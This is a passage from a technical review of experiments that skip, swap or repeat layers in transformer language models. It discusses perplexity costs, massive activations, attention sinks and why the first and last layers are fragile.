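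Garcia also tracked Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B through training. The gap between replacement damage and swap damage grew from initialization to the end of training, and it was concentrated in pairs of layers close together. This could mean that the layers learned to commute, or that replacement damage rose because the layers became more distinct, while swap damage stayed level or rose more slowly. Distinguishing between these explanations requires plotting the two kinds of damage separately, but the second seems at least as natural, since training gives the layers different things to do.

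All the models in these swap tests are dense, meaning that every token passes through the same weights in each layer. Many large recent models instead use a mixture of experts, in which a small router inside the layer picks a few of its many MLPs for each token. Swapping layers in these models could cause damage that the first-order argument doesn't cover. Moving a layer changes its router's input, and even a slight change can send a token to a different expert, so the layer's update can change abruptly where a dense layer's would change gradually. This may matter little if the old and new experts do similar work. An experimenter could separate the effect of changed routing from the rest of the swap's effect by running the swap twice, once with the routers working normally and once with every token sent to the experts it used in the intact model.

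## Skipping one layer or a span of layers

Skipping a layer removes its update, whereas swapping it with another layer applies the update earlier or later. How much performance drops depends on which layer is skipped and how many others are skipped with it. Skipping three neighbouring layers can reduce performance more or less than skipping three that are far apart, so results for single layers don't carry over directly to spans or scattered sets.

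### One layer at a time

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured the loss on held-out text from the Pile. Only the first layer was crucial. Skipping any other layer caused a "nearly imperceptible" rise in perplexity, but they read this off a plot whose scale also had to fit the first layer's much larger effect. A 5% rise in perplexity is only 0.05 nats of loss, which would be hard to see at that scale.

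Garcia gives exact figures for other models, and the costs there are small but real. Skipping layer 5, 13 or 15 of GPT-2-Medium raises perplexity by 5.1% to 6.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cheapest skips Garcia lists are layers 11 and 25, at 9.2% each, while layer 2 costs 24.1%. Qwen3-8B varies far more. Counting from 0, skipping layer 17 costs 2.5%, layer 10 costs 6.6%, layer 1 costs 23.0% and layer 6 costs 73.9%. Layer 7, right next to the most expensive of these, costs only 9.6%. So the depth profile needn't be a smooth bowl with high edges and a flat floor, and a single layer inside the network can matter more than one near the start. (Garcia's replacement test also gave a non-finite divergence for both neighbouring pairs that include layer 6, so something about that layer is unusual.)

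Why do most single skips cost so little? Belrose and colleagues made a second measurement that helps here. To a first approximation, a layer changes the loss by

f(x) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream. A negative value means that the update moves the stream in a direction that lowers the loss. In Pythia 6.9B, the cosine similarity between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time in every layer. It never exceeded 0.05 in size, which sounds negligible, but these vectors have about 8.4 million entries (4,096 numbers at each of 2,048 positions), and random vectors of that length rarely reach even 0.001.

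So nearly every layer moves the prediction in a helpful direction, and removing one layer's update leaves the others in place. But the approximation holds only for small updates, so it can't explain what happens at the first layer.

### Skip damage over the course of training

In *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) repeated the single-layer skip at five checkpoints in the training of five models: OLMo-2 at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, SmolLM2 1.7B and Pythia 1.4B. They tested all five on general text and three of them also on maths and code, giving 11 combinations of model and domain. For every layer except the first and last, they counted how often skipping it changed the top-ranked token over 4,608 predictions.

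On general text, average top-1 disagreement fell from 14.57% to 13.11% over training in OLMo-2 7B, but rose from 24.28% to 26.65% in OLMo-2 1B. The 1B model has 16 layers and the 7B model has 32, so each skip removes a larger share of the smaller model. These averages correspond to about 73–87% agreement, within the 72–95% range that Lad and colleagues report for their interventions. They look much worse than "nearly imperceptible", but top-1 disagreement also counts cases where two almost equally likely tokens switch places.

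The ranking of layers by how much damage skipping them causes is fairly stable across checkpoints. The rank correlation has a median of 0.906 between neighbouring checkpoints and is 0.675 between the first and last. But the first-to-last figure varies from 0.380 to 0.785 between combinations, and individual layers can change a lot even when the ranking is stable. The most-changed fifth of layers accounts for a median of 65.5% of all the change. In SmolLM2 on general text, five of the 22 measured layers account for about 85%. The layers that change most are mostly the same across domains, with a median correlation of 0.954 between the patterns of change in different domains.

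The least damaging layers matter most to someone choosing which layer to remove, but their ranking is less stable during training than that of the most damaging layers. Typically, only half of the least damaging layers at the first checkpoint are still in that group at the last one. In Pythia-160M, the two least damaging layers are 5 and 7 early in training and 8 and 9 at the end. The change matters little in that case, since the early pair causes only 0.79 percentage points more disagreement per skip than the later pair. The ranking can also depend on the objective used to choose layers for removal. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two objectives across three model families and finds that they lead to qualitatively different selections. It concludes that there may be no universal ranking.

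### The missing update and the response to it

Skipping a layer can become more damaging during training either because the layer's update grows or because later layers react more strongly to the loss of an update of the same size. Tao and colleagues separated these two effects in six training runs of Pythia-160M by comparing an early checkpoint with the final one.

They first divided the root-mean-square size of the missing update, f(x), by that of the residual stream the intact layer would have passed on, x + f(x). For each token and layer, they then took the smaller of the two checkpoints' ratios and removed just enough of each checkpoint's update to create a disturbance equal to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of that ratio. If the ratios were 0.4 and 0.6, for example, both checkpoints would receive disturbances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Finally, they ran the remaining layers as normal and measured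 how much the predictions changed.

Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is symmetric and can't exceed 0.69 nats.

| Averages, early → final checkpoint | Pythia-160M | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size of missing update | 0.3946 → 0.5927 | 0.3925 → 0.3915 |
| JS divergence at matched sizes | 0.02903 → 0.02641 | 0.006424 → 0.006200 |
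| JS divergence after a full skip | 0.0723 → 0.1216 | 0.02329 → 0.01799 |

In Pythia-160M, skips become more damaging even though the pooled response to a disturbance of fixed size falls slightly. The skips remove much larger updates, which evidently outweighs the weaker response.

The fall in the response depends on the size of the disturbance, though. At 25% of the matched size, the final model responds more strongly than the early one. At 50% there is no clear difference, and at 75% and 100% the final model responds less. The pooled figure averages over all four sizes, so including more small disturbances could have reversed its sign.

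OLMo-2 7B doesn't fit the same explanation. The damage from a full skip fell by 23%, but the average update kept its size and the matched response fell by only about 3.5%, so neither average explains the drop. It may come from a few influential layers whose updates shrank while those of other layers grew, leaving the average unchanged. Tao and colleagues don't claim to measure how much of the damage each factor causes, and this case shows why that would be difficult.

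The tolerance of single skips in Pythia-160M models doesn't seem to depend on later layers having learned to compensate for the particular update that is missing, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. Tao and colleagues tested this by replacing the missing update with disturbances of the same size in other directions. In the final models, the later layers damped the effect of the missing update slightly more than that of a random disturbance, but slightly less than that of an update borrowed from another token position. If they were repairing that specific omission, they should have damped its effect more than both. The test covered only three layers.

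### Cutting a span out of the middle

Sun and colleagues skipped a contiguous span of layers centred on the middle of Llama 2 and widened it step by step towards both ends. At one setting, the 7-billion-parameter model skips the middle five of its 32 layers. Its benchmark scores decline gradually as the span grows. BERT-Large behaves similarly.

They repeated this with the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. When they plotted the scores against the percentage of layers skipped, all three sizes followed similar curves. A quarter of the network is eight layers in the smallest model and 20 in the largest, so more layers can be skipped in the larger model for a similar effect on scores. This is consistent with the deeper model dividing similar work into smaller steps.

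Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers have uniform importance at every scale, but the curves don't fully support this. Every span in the experiment has the same centre, so a longer span also reaches closer to the sensitive layers at either end. The gradual decline could therefore come from the number of missing layers, their position, or both. Sliding a span of fixed length through the network would separate the two effects.

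Mistral-7B follows nearly the same trend as Llama 2, while Pythia-6.9B is less robust to the interventions overall, particularly to changes in layer order. Belrose and colleagues found that skipping a single layer in the same Pythia model had a barely noticeable effect, which illustrates why results for one layer don't predict results for many.

Sun and colleagues also tried to repair the 7-billion-parameter model after skipping layers. They trained all the remaining weights for one epoch on ARC, a set of science exam questions, and then tested on ARC Challenge. Fine-tuning slowed the loss of accuracy when fewer than about 30% of the layers (roughly nine or ten of the 32) were missing, but made the scores worse when more were missing. The 30% threshold comes from one task, one learning rate and one epoch, and longer training on more varied text might well change that threshold.

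Some of the gain could also come from practice at answering ARC questions rather than from repair. Garcia corrected for a similar effect in Qwen3-8B by separating the recovery from the model's general adaptation to the training text. In that study, 200 steps of LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, recovered 48–60% of the perplexity increase caused by removing layers.

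### Why the costs more than add up

Garcia reports the effect of skipping GPT-2-Medium layers both separately and together, so the figures can be used to study how the effects accumulate. The intact model has a perplexity of 19.19. Skipping layer 5 alone raises perplexity by 5.1%, layer 15 by 5.4% and layer 13 by 6.5%. Skipping layers 5 and 15 together raises it by 11.8%, compared with 10.5% if the separate increases are added. Skipping all three raises it by 22.3%. Garcia compares this with an additive 16.5%, but the three separate increases sum to 17.0%.

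Percentages slightly exaggerate the effect because they compound. Three independent rises of 5.1%, 5.4% and 6.5% would multiply to a rise of about 18%. Independent increases in loss simply add. The three single skips raise loss by a total of 0.165 nats, while skipping all three layers together raises it by 0.201 nats, about 22% more. For two layers, the excess is about 9%. Skipping layer 13 raises loss by 0.063 nats when the rest of the network is intact and by 0.090 nats when layers 5 and 15 are already skipped.

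Garcia's explanation is that each removal slightly disturbs the inputs of the later layers, so the next removal hits a network that is already working with unfamiliar inputs. There is also a simpler reason, which would apply even if no layer reacted to its changed input. Suppose that two skips change the final residual stream by e₁ and e₂, and that skipping both changes it by exactly e₁ + e₂. Expanding the loss to second order, the joint cost is

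cost(e₁) + cost(e₂) + e₁ᵀHe₂,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. The extra term is positive when both errors push the stream the same way along a direction in which the loss curves upwards. If the errors are identical and the loss starts at a flat minimum, skipping both layers costs four times as much as skipping one. If H curves equally in all directions and the errors are perpendicular, the extra term vanishes. Layers that make similar contributions can therefore be cheap to skip singly and expensive to skip together, because each covers for the other's absence. The GPT-2 figures can't show how much of the excess comes from this and how much from disturbed inputs.

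In larger models, the average damage per skipped layer also rises as the span gets longer. In Llama-3.1-8B, skipping layer 11 adds 0.088 nats, while skipping layers 7 to 11 adds an average of 0.123 per layer. In Qwen3-8B, skipping layer 17 alone adds 0.025 nats, and the average per layer is 0.035 for layers 17 to 19 and 0.076 for layers 17 to 21. Some of this rise comes from the selection methods rather than from accumulation, because they start with a layer that does little damage when skipped and then add more damaging ones. That effect can't be subtracted without measuring the damage from skipping each layer in the span on its own.

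### Neighbouring or scattered layers

Curvature is one reason to spread skips out, because neighbouring layers may have similar updates, so the errors from skipping them would overlap more. One reason to keep skips together is that removing a contiguous span leaves only one layer receiving its input directly from an unfamiliar predecessor, while removing three scattered layers leaves three.

Garcia's removal tests allow a rough comparison. The percentages below are increases in perplexity.

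| Model, layers skipped | Contiguous span | Scattered, or only partly adjacent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, three | 9–11: 39.1%; 24–26: 40.3% | 10, 11, 25: 28.3%; 14, 19, 22: 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five | 7–11: 84.7%; 22–26: 85.0% | 10, 11, 12, 25, 28: 57.2%; 3, 6, 16, 19, 29: 142.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, three | 17–19: 11.2% | 17, 21, 26: 15.3%; 10, 20, 25: 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, five | 17–21: 46.2% | 17, 21, 26, 28, 30: 55.1%; 7, 12, 17, 22, 27: 60.6% |

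The best sets of layers to skip in Llama-3.1-8B come from two separate regions, while in Qwen3-8B it is better to stay within one. Location seems to matter more than spacing. In Qwen3-8B, skipping layers around 15 to 21 does relatively little harm, and spreading the skips out means skipping layers outside that region. In Llama-3.1-8B, the set of five that includes layers 3 and 6 does badly despite being well spread. These results don't isolate the effect of spacing, which would require comparing nearby and distant layers that are equally harmful to skip on their own.

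An older paper, *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019), found that removing every other layer was hard to beat and that removing consecutive chunks was harmful. But its models were trained with random layers dropped throughout, so they had often seen a single missing layer and only rarely a long gap. Removing alternate layers therefore resembles their training conditions more closely. According to *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026), large language models are now rarely trained this way. Their tolerance of skips must then come mostly from ordinary training and the residual architecture.

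### Skipping only the attention or only the MLP

A layer makes two additions to the residual stream, and an experimenter can leave out either one. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, compared the two in frozen models. They scored each component by

1 − cos(input, output),

where the output includes the residual connection, so a low score means that the component barely turns the vector. They then removed the lowest-scoring components all at once. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks.

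| Removed | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| 8 attention components | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| 8 MLPs | 61.9 | 53.4 |
| 8 whole layers | 60.7 | 58.6 |

Removing eight attention components barely affects performance, while removing eight MLPs lowers it by 6.3 points in Llama-2-13B and 16.9 in Mistral-7B. In Llama-2-13B, removing eight whole layers is only slightly worse than removing eight MLPs, which suggests that most of the damage from skipping a layer comes from losing its MLP. This comparison is only approximate because He and colleagues score layers and components separately, so the eight MLPs may not come from the same eight layers.

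Removing whole layers from Mistral-7B does less harm than removing only MLPs, which seems paradoxical. Most of the difference comes from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense completion, on which the model scores 33.6 without the MLPs and 63.9 without the layers. The averages over the other seven benchmarks differ by less than two points. The difference could arise because the MLPs and the whole layers were removed at different positions, or because attention components do harm when the MLPs they normally work with are gone.

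The follow-up, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026), extends the result to Llama-3-70B, where removing half of the attention components reduces performance by 1.8%. He et al. describe removing MLPs as catastrophic, because the model loses much of its ability to distinguish between tokens. They say attention is redundant because each position attends to few others, the vectors at different positions have become alike, and attention's outputs are small. All three limit how much attention changes the residual stream, so the missing update is small, in the terms used for the Pythia-160M experiment.

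They also find attention redundancy in randomly initialized models, which suggests that the architecture is part of the cause. A random model has no performance to lose, so "redundancy" there can only mean that attention barely changes its input. The score measures how much a component changes the residual stream but ignores how strongly later layers respond, so removing a low-scoring component can still do serious harm. Garcia used Block Influence, a related score for whole layers, to choose three layers to remove from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the selected layers, 2, 3 and 5, raised perplexity almost sixfold.

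However, the contrast between attention and MLPs doesn't depend entirely on such scores. *ElastiFormer* (2024) removed components of Gemma-2-2b-it at random, and predictions got worse faster when MLPs were removed than when attention heads were. The comparison is uneven, because a head is only part of an attention component, and an MLP usually has more parameters than the whole attention component beside it. The contrast also doesn't hold for every transformer. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026), the image model DINOv2 was slightly more accurate on average after losing eight MLPs.

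## Why the first and last layers are different

The usual summary of these experiments, that the middle layers are robust and the two ends are not, is accurate for the first layer of the decoder-only (text-generating) models tested so far. It is only partly accurate for the last layer, and it leaves out some fragile layers in between. Several explanations exist for the failures at each end, but most rest on measurements of intact models or on the same skips and swaps they are meant to explain. Researchers have tested one explanation directly, by deleting and replacing a handful of extremely large values in the residual stream.

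### How special the two ends are

There is strong evidence that the first layer is crucial. Skipping or swapping it ruined performance in every GPT-2 and Pythia model that Lad and colleagues plotted, and Belrose and colleagues found no other crucial layer in Pythia 6.9B. In GPT-2-Medium, Garcia measured a replacement distance of 2.60 nats between the first two layers, compared with 0.036 nats for the most similar pair. BERT-base, however, still works when its first two layers are swapped.

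The evidence on the last layer is mixed. In the first version of their paper, Lad and colleagues write that removing or moving the final layer breaks the model. But in their own swap tests, GPT-2 largely keeps working, unlike Pythia. Belrose and colleagues saw little effect from skipping the last layer of Pythia 6.9B, which Lad and colleagues also tested, and both groups used text from the Pile.

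Part of the conflict may come from treating skips and swaps alike. Swapping the last two layers could do more harm than skipping one of them, because the second-to-last layer then runs on an input that already contains the final layer's update, and its output goes directly to the unembedding.

Garcia's results for Qwen3-8B, a newer model, suggest that the last layer matters a good deal. Skipping layers 1, 2 and 3 (counting from 0) gives a perplexity of 25.60, and also skipping layer 29 and the last layer, 35, triples it to 77.66. The two extra skips add 1.11 nats of loss, while skipping three other late layers (28, 31 and 32) in the otherwise intact model adds only 0.39. However, the model was already badly damaged before the two extra skips, and layer 29 could be responsible for some of the increase.

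Skipping layer 6, an interior layer, raises perplexity by 73.9% in the same tests. Other interior layers may also be fragile, since Garcia reports the effect of skipping a single layer for only six of the 36.

Early layers also interact strongly. Skipping layers 1 and 2 raises perplexity by 422.8%, while skipping layers 1, 2 and 3 raises it by only 111.8%. So when layers 1 and 2 are missing, keeping layer 3 makes perplexity worse. Layer 3's update evidently depends heavily on what the first two add, which means its cross terms are large.

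### The first layer as part of the embedding

Lad and colleagues infer from the damage that the first layer is more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. On this view, it converts a token's embedding, which doesn't depend on the surrounding text, into the form that all later layers were trained to use.

This fits Pythia particularly well. Its attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding. Its output is therefore always the same for a given token, and one could compute it in advance for the whole vocabulary and store it in a second table. GPT-2's first MLP runs after the first attention component and so receives some context, yet GPT-2 also depends on its first layer.

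The explanation predicts that later layers will fail on raw embeddings, but competing explanations predict this too. More specifically, it predicts that replacing the first layer with a substitute that depends only on the token should restore most of the model's performance. To test this, an experimenter could record the first layer's average update for each token, then skip the layer and add the recorded average instead. If performance mostly recovered, the first layer would be acting as a lookup table. If it didn't, the context that the layer brings in would have to matter too.

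### The size of the first update

Another explanation, which Lad and colleagues label speculation, is that the first and last layers change the residual stream by a larger proportion than other layers do.

An example with invented numbers shows why an update's size relative to the residual stream matters. Suppose a token's embedding has length 1 and the first layer adds a perpendicular update of length 3. Skipping that layer turns the residual stream by about 72 degrees. If the residual stream deeper in the network has length 100 and a layer adds a perpendicular update of length 10, skipping that layer turns the stream by only about 6 degrees, even though the update is more than three times as long as the first one. After normalization, the next layer's input therefore changes a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

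This would also explain the damage from swaps. The first layer's update makes up most of the second layer's usual input, so the second layer may compute something quite different when it runs on the embedding alone. Fernando and Guitchounts's results for Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this, since the update's share of the layer's Jacobian is highest at the start. However, they measured how sensitive the update is to its input, not the update's length.

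Applying Tao and colleagues' method of matching disturbances to two layers instead of two checkpoints would be a good way to test whether the size of the first layer's update alone explains the layer's importance. If removing part of that update did no more harm than an equally large relative disturbance in a middle layer, size would be a sufficient explanation. If it did more harm, the content of the update would matter too. The two explanations are compatible, because a layer that rewrites the embedding has to make a large change.

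### Gathering tokens into words

Many words and names span several tokens. Lad and colleagues propose that the earliest layers combine these tokens, a process they call detokenization. They found that early attention heads put more of their attention on the previous five tokens than later heads do. Attention's contribution to the residual stream, relative to the MLP's, is also larger in the first few layers.

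They also looked for attention heads that combine the pieces of a word, using two sets of 16-token inputs. The last four tokens formed a single word in only one of the sets. In that set, head 5 of layer 2 in Pythia 2.8B attended strongly from the last piece of the word to the first, and this pattern was absent in the comparison set.

All of this evidence describes attention in intact models. The trend in local attention also has another possible cause. After the first few layers, many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, for reasons explained below. That leaves less for the previous five tokens, even if the heads that combine words are still doing so.

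Detokenization also seems to be spread over too many layers to explain why skipping the first layer does so much damage. Combining tokens is thought to take several early layers, but in Pythia 6.9B only skipping the first has an obvious effect. If detokenization were the main reason, skipping just the first layer's attention should cause much of the damage, and the damage should be worst at the last tokens of multi-token words. An experimenter could test both predictions by skipping the attention and the MLP separately and scoring those tokens apart from the rest.

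### Massive activations and attention sinks

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one example from Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,000, while the median is about 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in that example are this extreme. They always occur in the same two of each token's 4,096 entries, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in the output of the second layer and stay nearly constant until close to the end of the network.

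The researchers then altered these numbers at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally.

| Change to the massive activations | Llama 2 7B: perplexity, accuracy | Llama 2 13B: perplexity, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47, 68.95% | 4.88, 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite, 36.75% | 5,729, 37.50% |
| Set to their average values | 5.47, 68.94% | 4.88, 71.92% |

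The perplexity is for WikiText, and the accuracy is an average over five multiple-choice tasks, on which guessing would score about 40%. Setting a few activations to zero ruins the model's performance, while replacing them with constants has almost no effect. As a control, the researchers set the same number of ordinary activations to zero, and performance didn't drop. The model therefore depends on these few activations, even though they carry almost no information about the text.

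Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* how massive activations arise. In many current models, the MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. One or two early MLPs amplify a particular input direction very strongly in this way. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map pushes the token towards the amplified direction. This happens with almost any first token; in Qwen3-8B, 99.93% of the vocabulary develops massive activations when placed first.

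Normalization then turns these tokens into nearly identical vectors. Take a vector of 4,096 numbers in which two entries are 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest are about 0.2. Root-mean-square normalization divides everything by about 47, which gives 55, 32 and thousands of values near 0.004. The token's own content has almost vanished, so attention heads receive practically the same vector in every prompt. Many heads learn to direct most of their attention to it. Such a token is called an attention sink, and it gives a head somewhere to put its attention when no other token is relevant. (Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head can't simply attend to nothing.)

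Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, intervened one step earlier, on the input to the MLP that produces the massive activations. In Llama-3.2-1B, this input has 2,048 entries, and for the first token one of them averages 8.8, far above the others. Setting this entry to −7.5 or lower eliminated the massive activations and reduced the share of the next layer's attention on the first token from 0.89 to about 0.46.

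They conclude that this single entry controls the massive activations, but that seems too strong. The attention share stayed near 0.89 for every value above about −2.5, including zero, so the other entries must be enough to keep the sink in place without this one. Even 0.46 is a lot of attention, since in a 20-token sentence the first token would get an average of 0.18 if attention were spread evenly over the available tokens.

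Attention sinks also help explain why middle layers are easier to skip than the layer that creates the massive activations. Once these activations are in the residual stream, the skip connections carry them past any removed layer. Each middle layer adds very little to them, so removing it hardly changes them.

### The fragile layer in Qwen3-8B

Sun, Canziani and colleagues list the layers that create massive activations and the later layers that cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. They count attention and MLP blocks as separate layers, so the table below converts their figures to whole layers, numbered from 0 to match Garcia.

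| Model (layers) | Created in layer | Cancelled in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 3 | 38, 39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (28) | 3, 4 | 26, 27 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (48) | 4 | 44–47 |
| Qwen3 8B (36) | 6 | 34, 35 |
| Qwen3 14B (40) | 6 | 39 |

In Qwen3-8B, the massive activations arise in layer 6, the same layer that is so damaging to skip. *Mind the Spike* (2026), a study of massive activations in models that process images and text, also places Qwen3-8B's massive activations for text in layer 6. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, since Garcia picked out layer 6 for its replacement distances, not for anything to do with massive activations. Of the 35 neighbouring pairs, only the first and the two that include layer 6 gave non-finite results. Copying a neighbour over layer 6 removes the MLP that creates the activations, while copying layer 6 over a neighbour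 makes that MLP run twice.

The size of the damage is harder to explain. Deleting the massive activations from Llama 2 13B raised its perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, but skipping layer 6 of Qwen3-8B raised that model's perplexity from 12.09 to only 21.07. If the skip removes the massive activations, Qwen3-8B must depend on them far less than Llama 2 13B does.

Another layer may create them instead, and layer 16 is a candidate. *Mind the Spike* reports that image-and-text models built on Qwen3-8B develop massive activations for some image tokens in that layer, in the same entry of the vector, with MLP weights largely inherited from the language model. So layer 16 can produce them when it receives suitable input. That the first token provides such input when layer 6 is skipped is a guess, but it would be easy to check in the residual stream.

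A direct test of the explanation would be to skip layer 6, write the usual massive activations into the first token's vector and run the remaining layers. If this reduced the damage to that of an ordinary skip, such as the 9.6% for layer 7, the missing activations would account for most of layer 6's importance. Sun, Chen and colleagues' test with average values suggests that constants would be enough. But in their test, the layer that creates the activations had already run, so the rest of its update was still present. Restoring only the activations might therefore repair just part of the damage in Qwen3-8B.

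If the explanation holds for other models, layer 6 of Qwen3-14B should be fragile, and so should layer 3 of Llama 2 13B, perhaps more so than the layers just before it. In Llama 2 7B the fragile layer would be layer 1, which is consistent with Sun, Pickett and colleagues' finding that skipping early layers of that model is catastrophic.

But none of these layers is the first. Skipping layer 0 might stop the massive activations from forming later, because it changes the input to the MLP that creates them. It also removes the first update to every other token, so restoring a few numbers at the first token probably wouldn't be enough to undo the damage. Massive activations therefore explain the fragility of layers a little further in better than that of the first layer.

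Fragile layers of this kind may not exist in every architecture. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and varied the normalization. Adding a second normalization after each attention component and MLP reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The models' tendency to form sinks barely changed, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. Certain kinds of gated attention, which can scale down attention's output directly, removed both the massive activations and the sinks with little downside. If the explanation for layer 6 is right, these models should have no layers that are fragile for this reason.

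Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model that uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, has no single layer where a lasting sink forms. According to *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), sinks in this model appear, vanish and reappear at different depths. In one test, a sink formed at some point on 27 prompts, but only five of these sinks remained at the next full-attention layer. It would be interesting to see whether the damage from skipping layers is also spread over more layers in this model.

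### What makes the last layers sensitive

The unembedding acts directly on the last layer's output, so no later layer can correct or amplify an error there. Having no later layers could therefore protect the model as easily as harm it. Tao and colleagues also found no sign that later layers in Pythia-160M repair the particular update that a skip removes, so the tolerance of middle layers may not depend much on repair. And the last layer is next to the unembedding in every model, so its position can't explain why GPT-2 survives a swap there and Pythia doesn't.

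A more specific explanation concerns the neurons in late MLPs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Lad and colleagues call a neuron a prediction neuron if it strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron if it strongly lowers them. Prediction neurons become common around the middle of the network and peak about 85% of the way through. In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber them. MLP updates also grow towards the end in all 11 models they measured, so the size explanation could apply too.

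Lad and colleagues suggest that these last layers remove features that are no longer needed and adjust the model's confidence. In some Pythia models, the predictions become less certain in the final layers, as if the model were correcting earlier overconfidence. Skipping the last layer of such a model should then leave it too confident. Swapping the last two layers instead produces very high entropy. The explanation doesn't obviously predict this result, but the result doesn't refute it, because a swap keeps the suppression neurons and only runs them earlier.

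To test whether groups of these neurons carry useful information, Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from the activity of 32 of them in GPT-2 XL whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. This shows that the neurons carry the information, but not that the model fails without it. One could test that by switching off only the suppression neurons in the last layer and comparing the damage with that of skipping the whole layer. The Phi models would be good candidates because about a quarter of their neurons per layer are suppression neurons, several times the share in GPT-2 or Pythia.

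The last layers also cancel the massive activations, but this probably has little to do with why those layers are sensitive. If the final layer fails to cancel them, the error directly affects only the predictions made at the few tokens that carry them, because no later attention layer can spread it to other positions. Averaged over a long text, the damage should be small.

The last layer may also mirror the first, converting the residual stream from the form that the middle layers share into one suited to the unembedding. Lad and colleagues only speculate about this symmetry. It would explain why swapping the last two layers can do more harm than skipping the last one, because after a swap the second-to-last layer would receive vectors already in output form. Skipping the last layer and retraining only the unembedding would help to test the idea. If the predictions recovered, the last layer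 would mostly have been converting the residual stream in this way.

### How many layers count as boundary layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues counted boundary layers by grouping layers that leave similar vectors in the residual stream. They found two beginning and two ending layers in Llama 2 7B, and three beginning and one or two ending layers in Llama 2 13B. However, they also described the 13B model's early groups as layer 0 and layers 1 to 3, which would make four beginning layers.

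These early boundaries are close to the layers where massive activations appear, which are the second layer in the smaller model and the fourth in the larger one. The activations may partly explain why the groups look so distinct, since they make the vectors that contain them nearly identical from one middle layer to the next. Leaving out the first token and the other affected tokens would show how much of the boundary remains.

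They repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using 100 text samples, and found a single ending layer at every size. Their account of the beginning group is inconsistent. The text says that its share of the network shrinks as models grow, while the summary says that the number of beginning layers grows in proportion to the total. These can't both be literally true, but the number could rise while the share falls, as it would if a 6-layer model had one beginning layer (17%) and a 36-layer model had two (6%).

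Other criteria put different numbers of layers in the first and last groups. Garcia's replacement distances divide GPT-2-Medium into layers 0–2, 3–12 and 13–23, so the last group contains nearly half the network. In Pythia 6.9B, only the first layer stands out for the damage caused by skipping it, although the similarity method also separates the last layer. So a model may lose little when a layer is skipped, even if that layer's output is quite different from the outputs of the layers before it.

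## Replacing one layer with another, and repeating layers

Swapping the order of two layers can do almost no harm even when neither layer can replace the other, as in the worked example with perpendicular updates. The same can be true in trained models. Repeating a block of layers differs from replacing a layer because every original layer still runs, and several people report that repetition improves frozen models.

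### One layer in place of the whole middle

In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues gave every layer in a span around the middle the weights of the centre layer, number 16, so that the model ran this one layer repeatedly. They left the outer layers unchanged. In BERT-Large, they did the same with layer 12. They then widened the span, as in their skipping experiment.

Replacing the middle layers with copies of a single layer (layer 16 in Llama 2) quickly reduced scores to the level of guessing. In both models, this was the worst of all the variants tested, and clearly worse than skipping the same layers.

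The result rules out the possibility that all the middle layers compute the same function, since the copies would then have changed nothing. It is weaker evidence of how much any two layers differ, because the errors accumulate. Suppose that five middle layers each add an update of length 1, that these updates are perpendicular, and that none of them depends on its input. Skipping all five leaves an error of length √5, or about 2.2. Running the centre layer five times omits the other four updates and adds four extra copies of the centre layer's own, which gives an error of √(4² + 4), or about 4.5. For n layers, repetition leaves an error √(n − 1) times as long as skipping does, so its disadvantage grows with the number of layers replaced.

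Sun and colleagues attribute the damage to repetition pushing the hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream) out of the space that the middle layers share. To check, they compared hidden states at different depths after either skipping five middle layers or replacing them with copies of the centre layer. When the layers are skipped, the cosine similarities follow the same trend as in the intact model. When they are replaced, the hidden states drift away from one another as the centre layer repeats, and their variance rises sharply in the last two layers.

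This shows that drift accompanies the low scores, but the missing updates and the surplus copies could also do harm without drift out of the usual range. Scaling down the copies' updates until their total matches the size of the updates they replace would help separate these effects. If the scores then rose to the level seen with skipping, drift would account for most of the extra damage.

The drift also bears on the idea that middle layers refine a single estimate. If a layer moved the residual stream part of the way towards a fixed target on each pass, its updates would shrink and the stream would eventually settle. Layer 16 evidently keeps moving the stream. The test covers only this centre layer, so other layers might behave differently.

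### Twelve copies of one BERT layer

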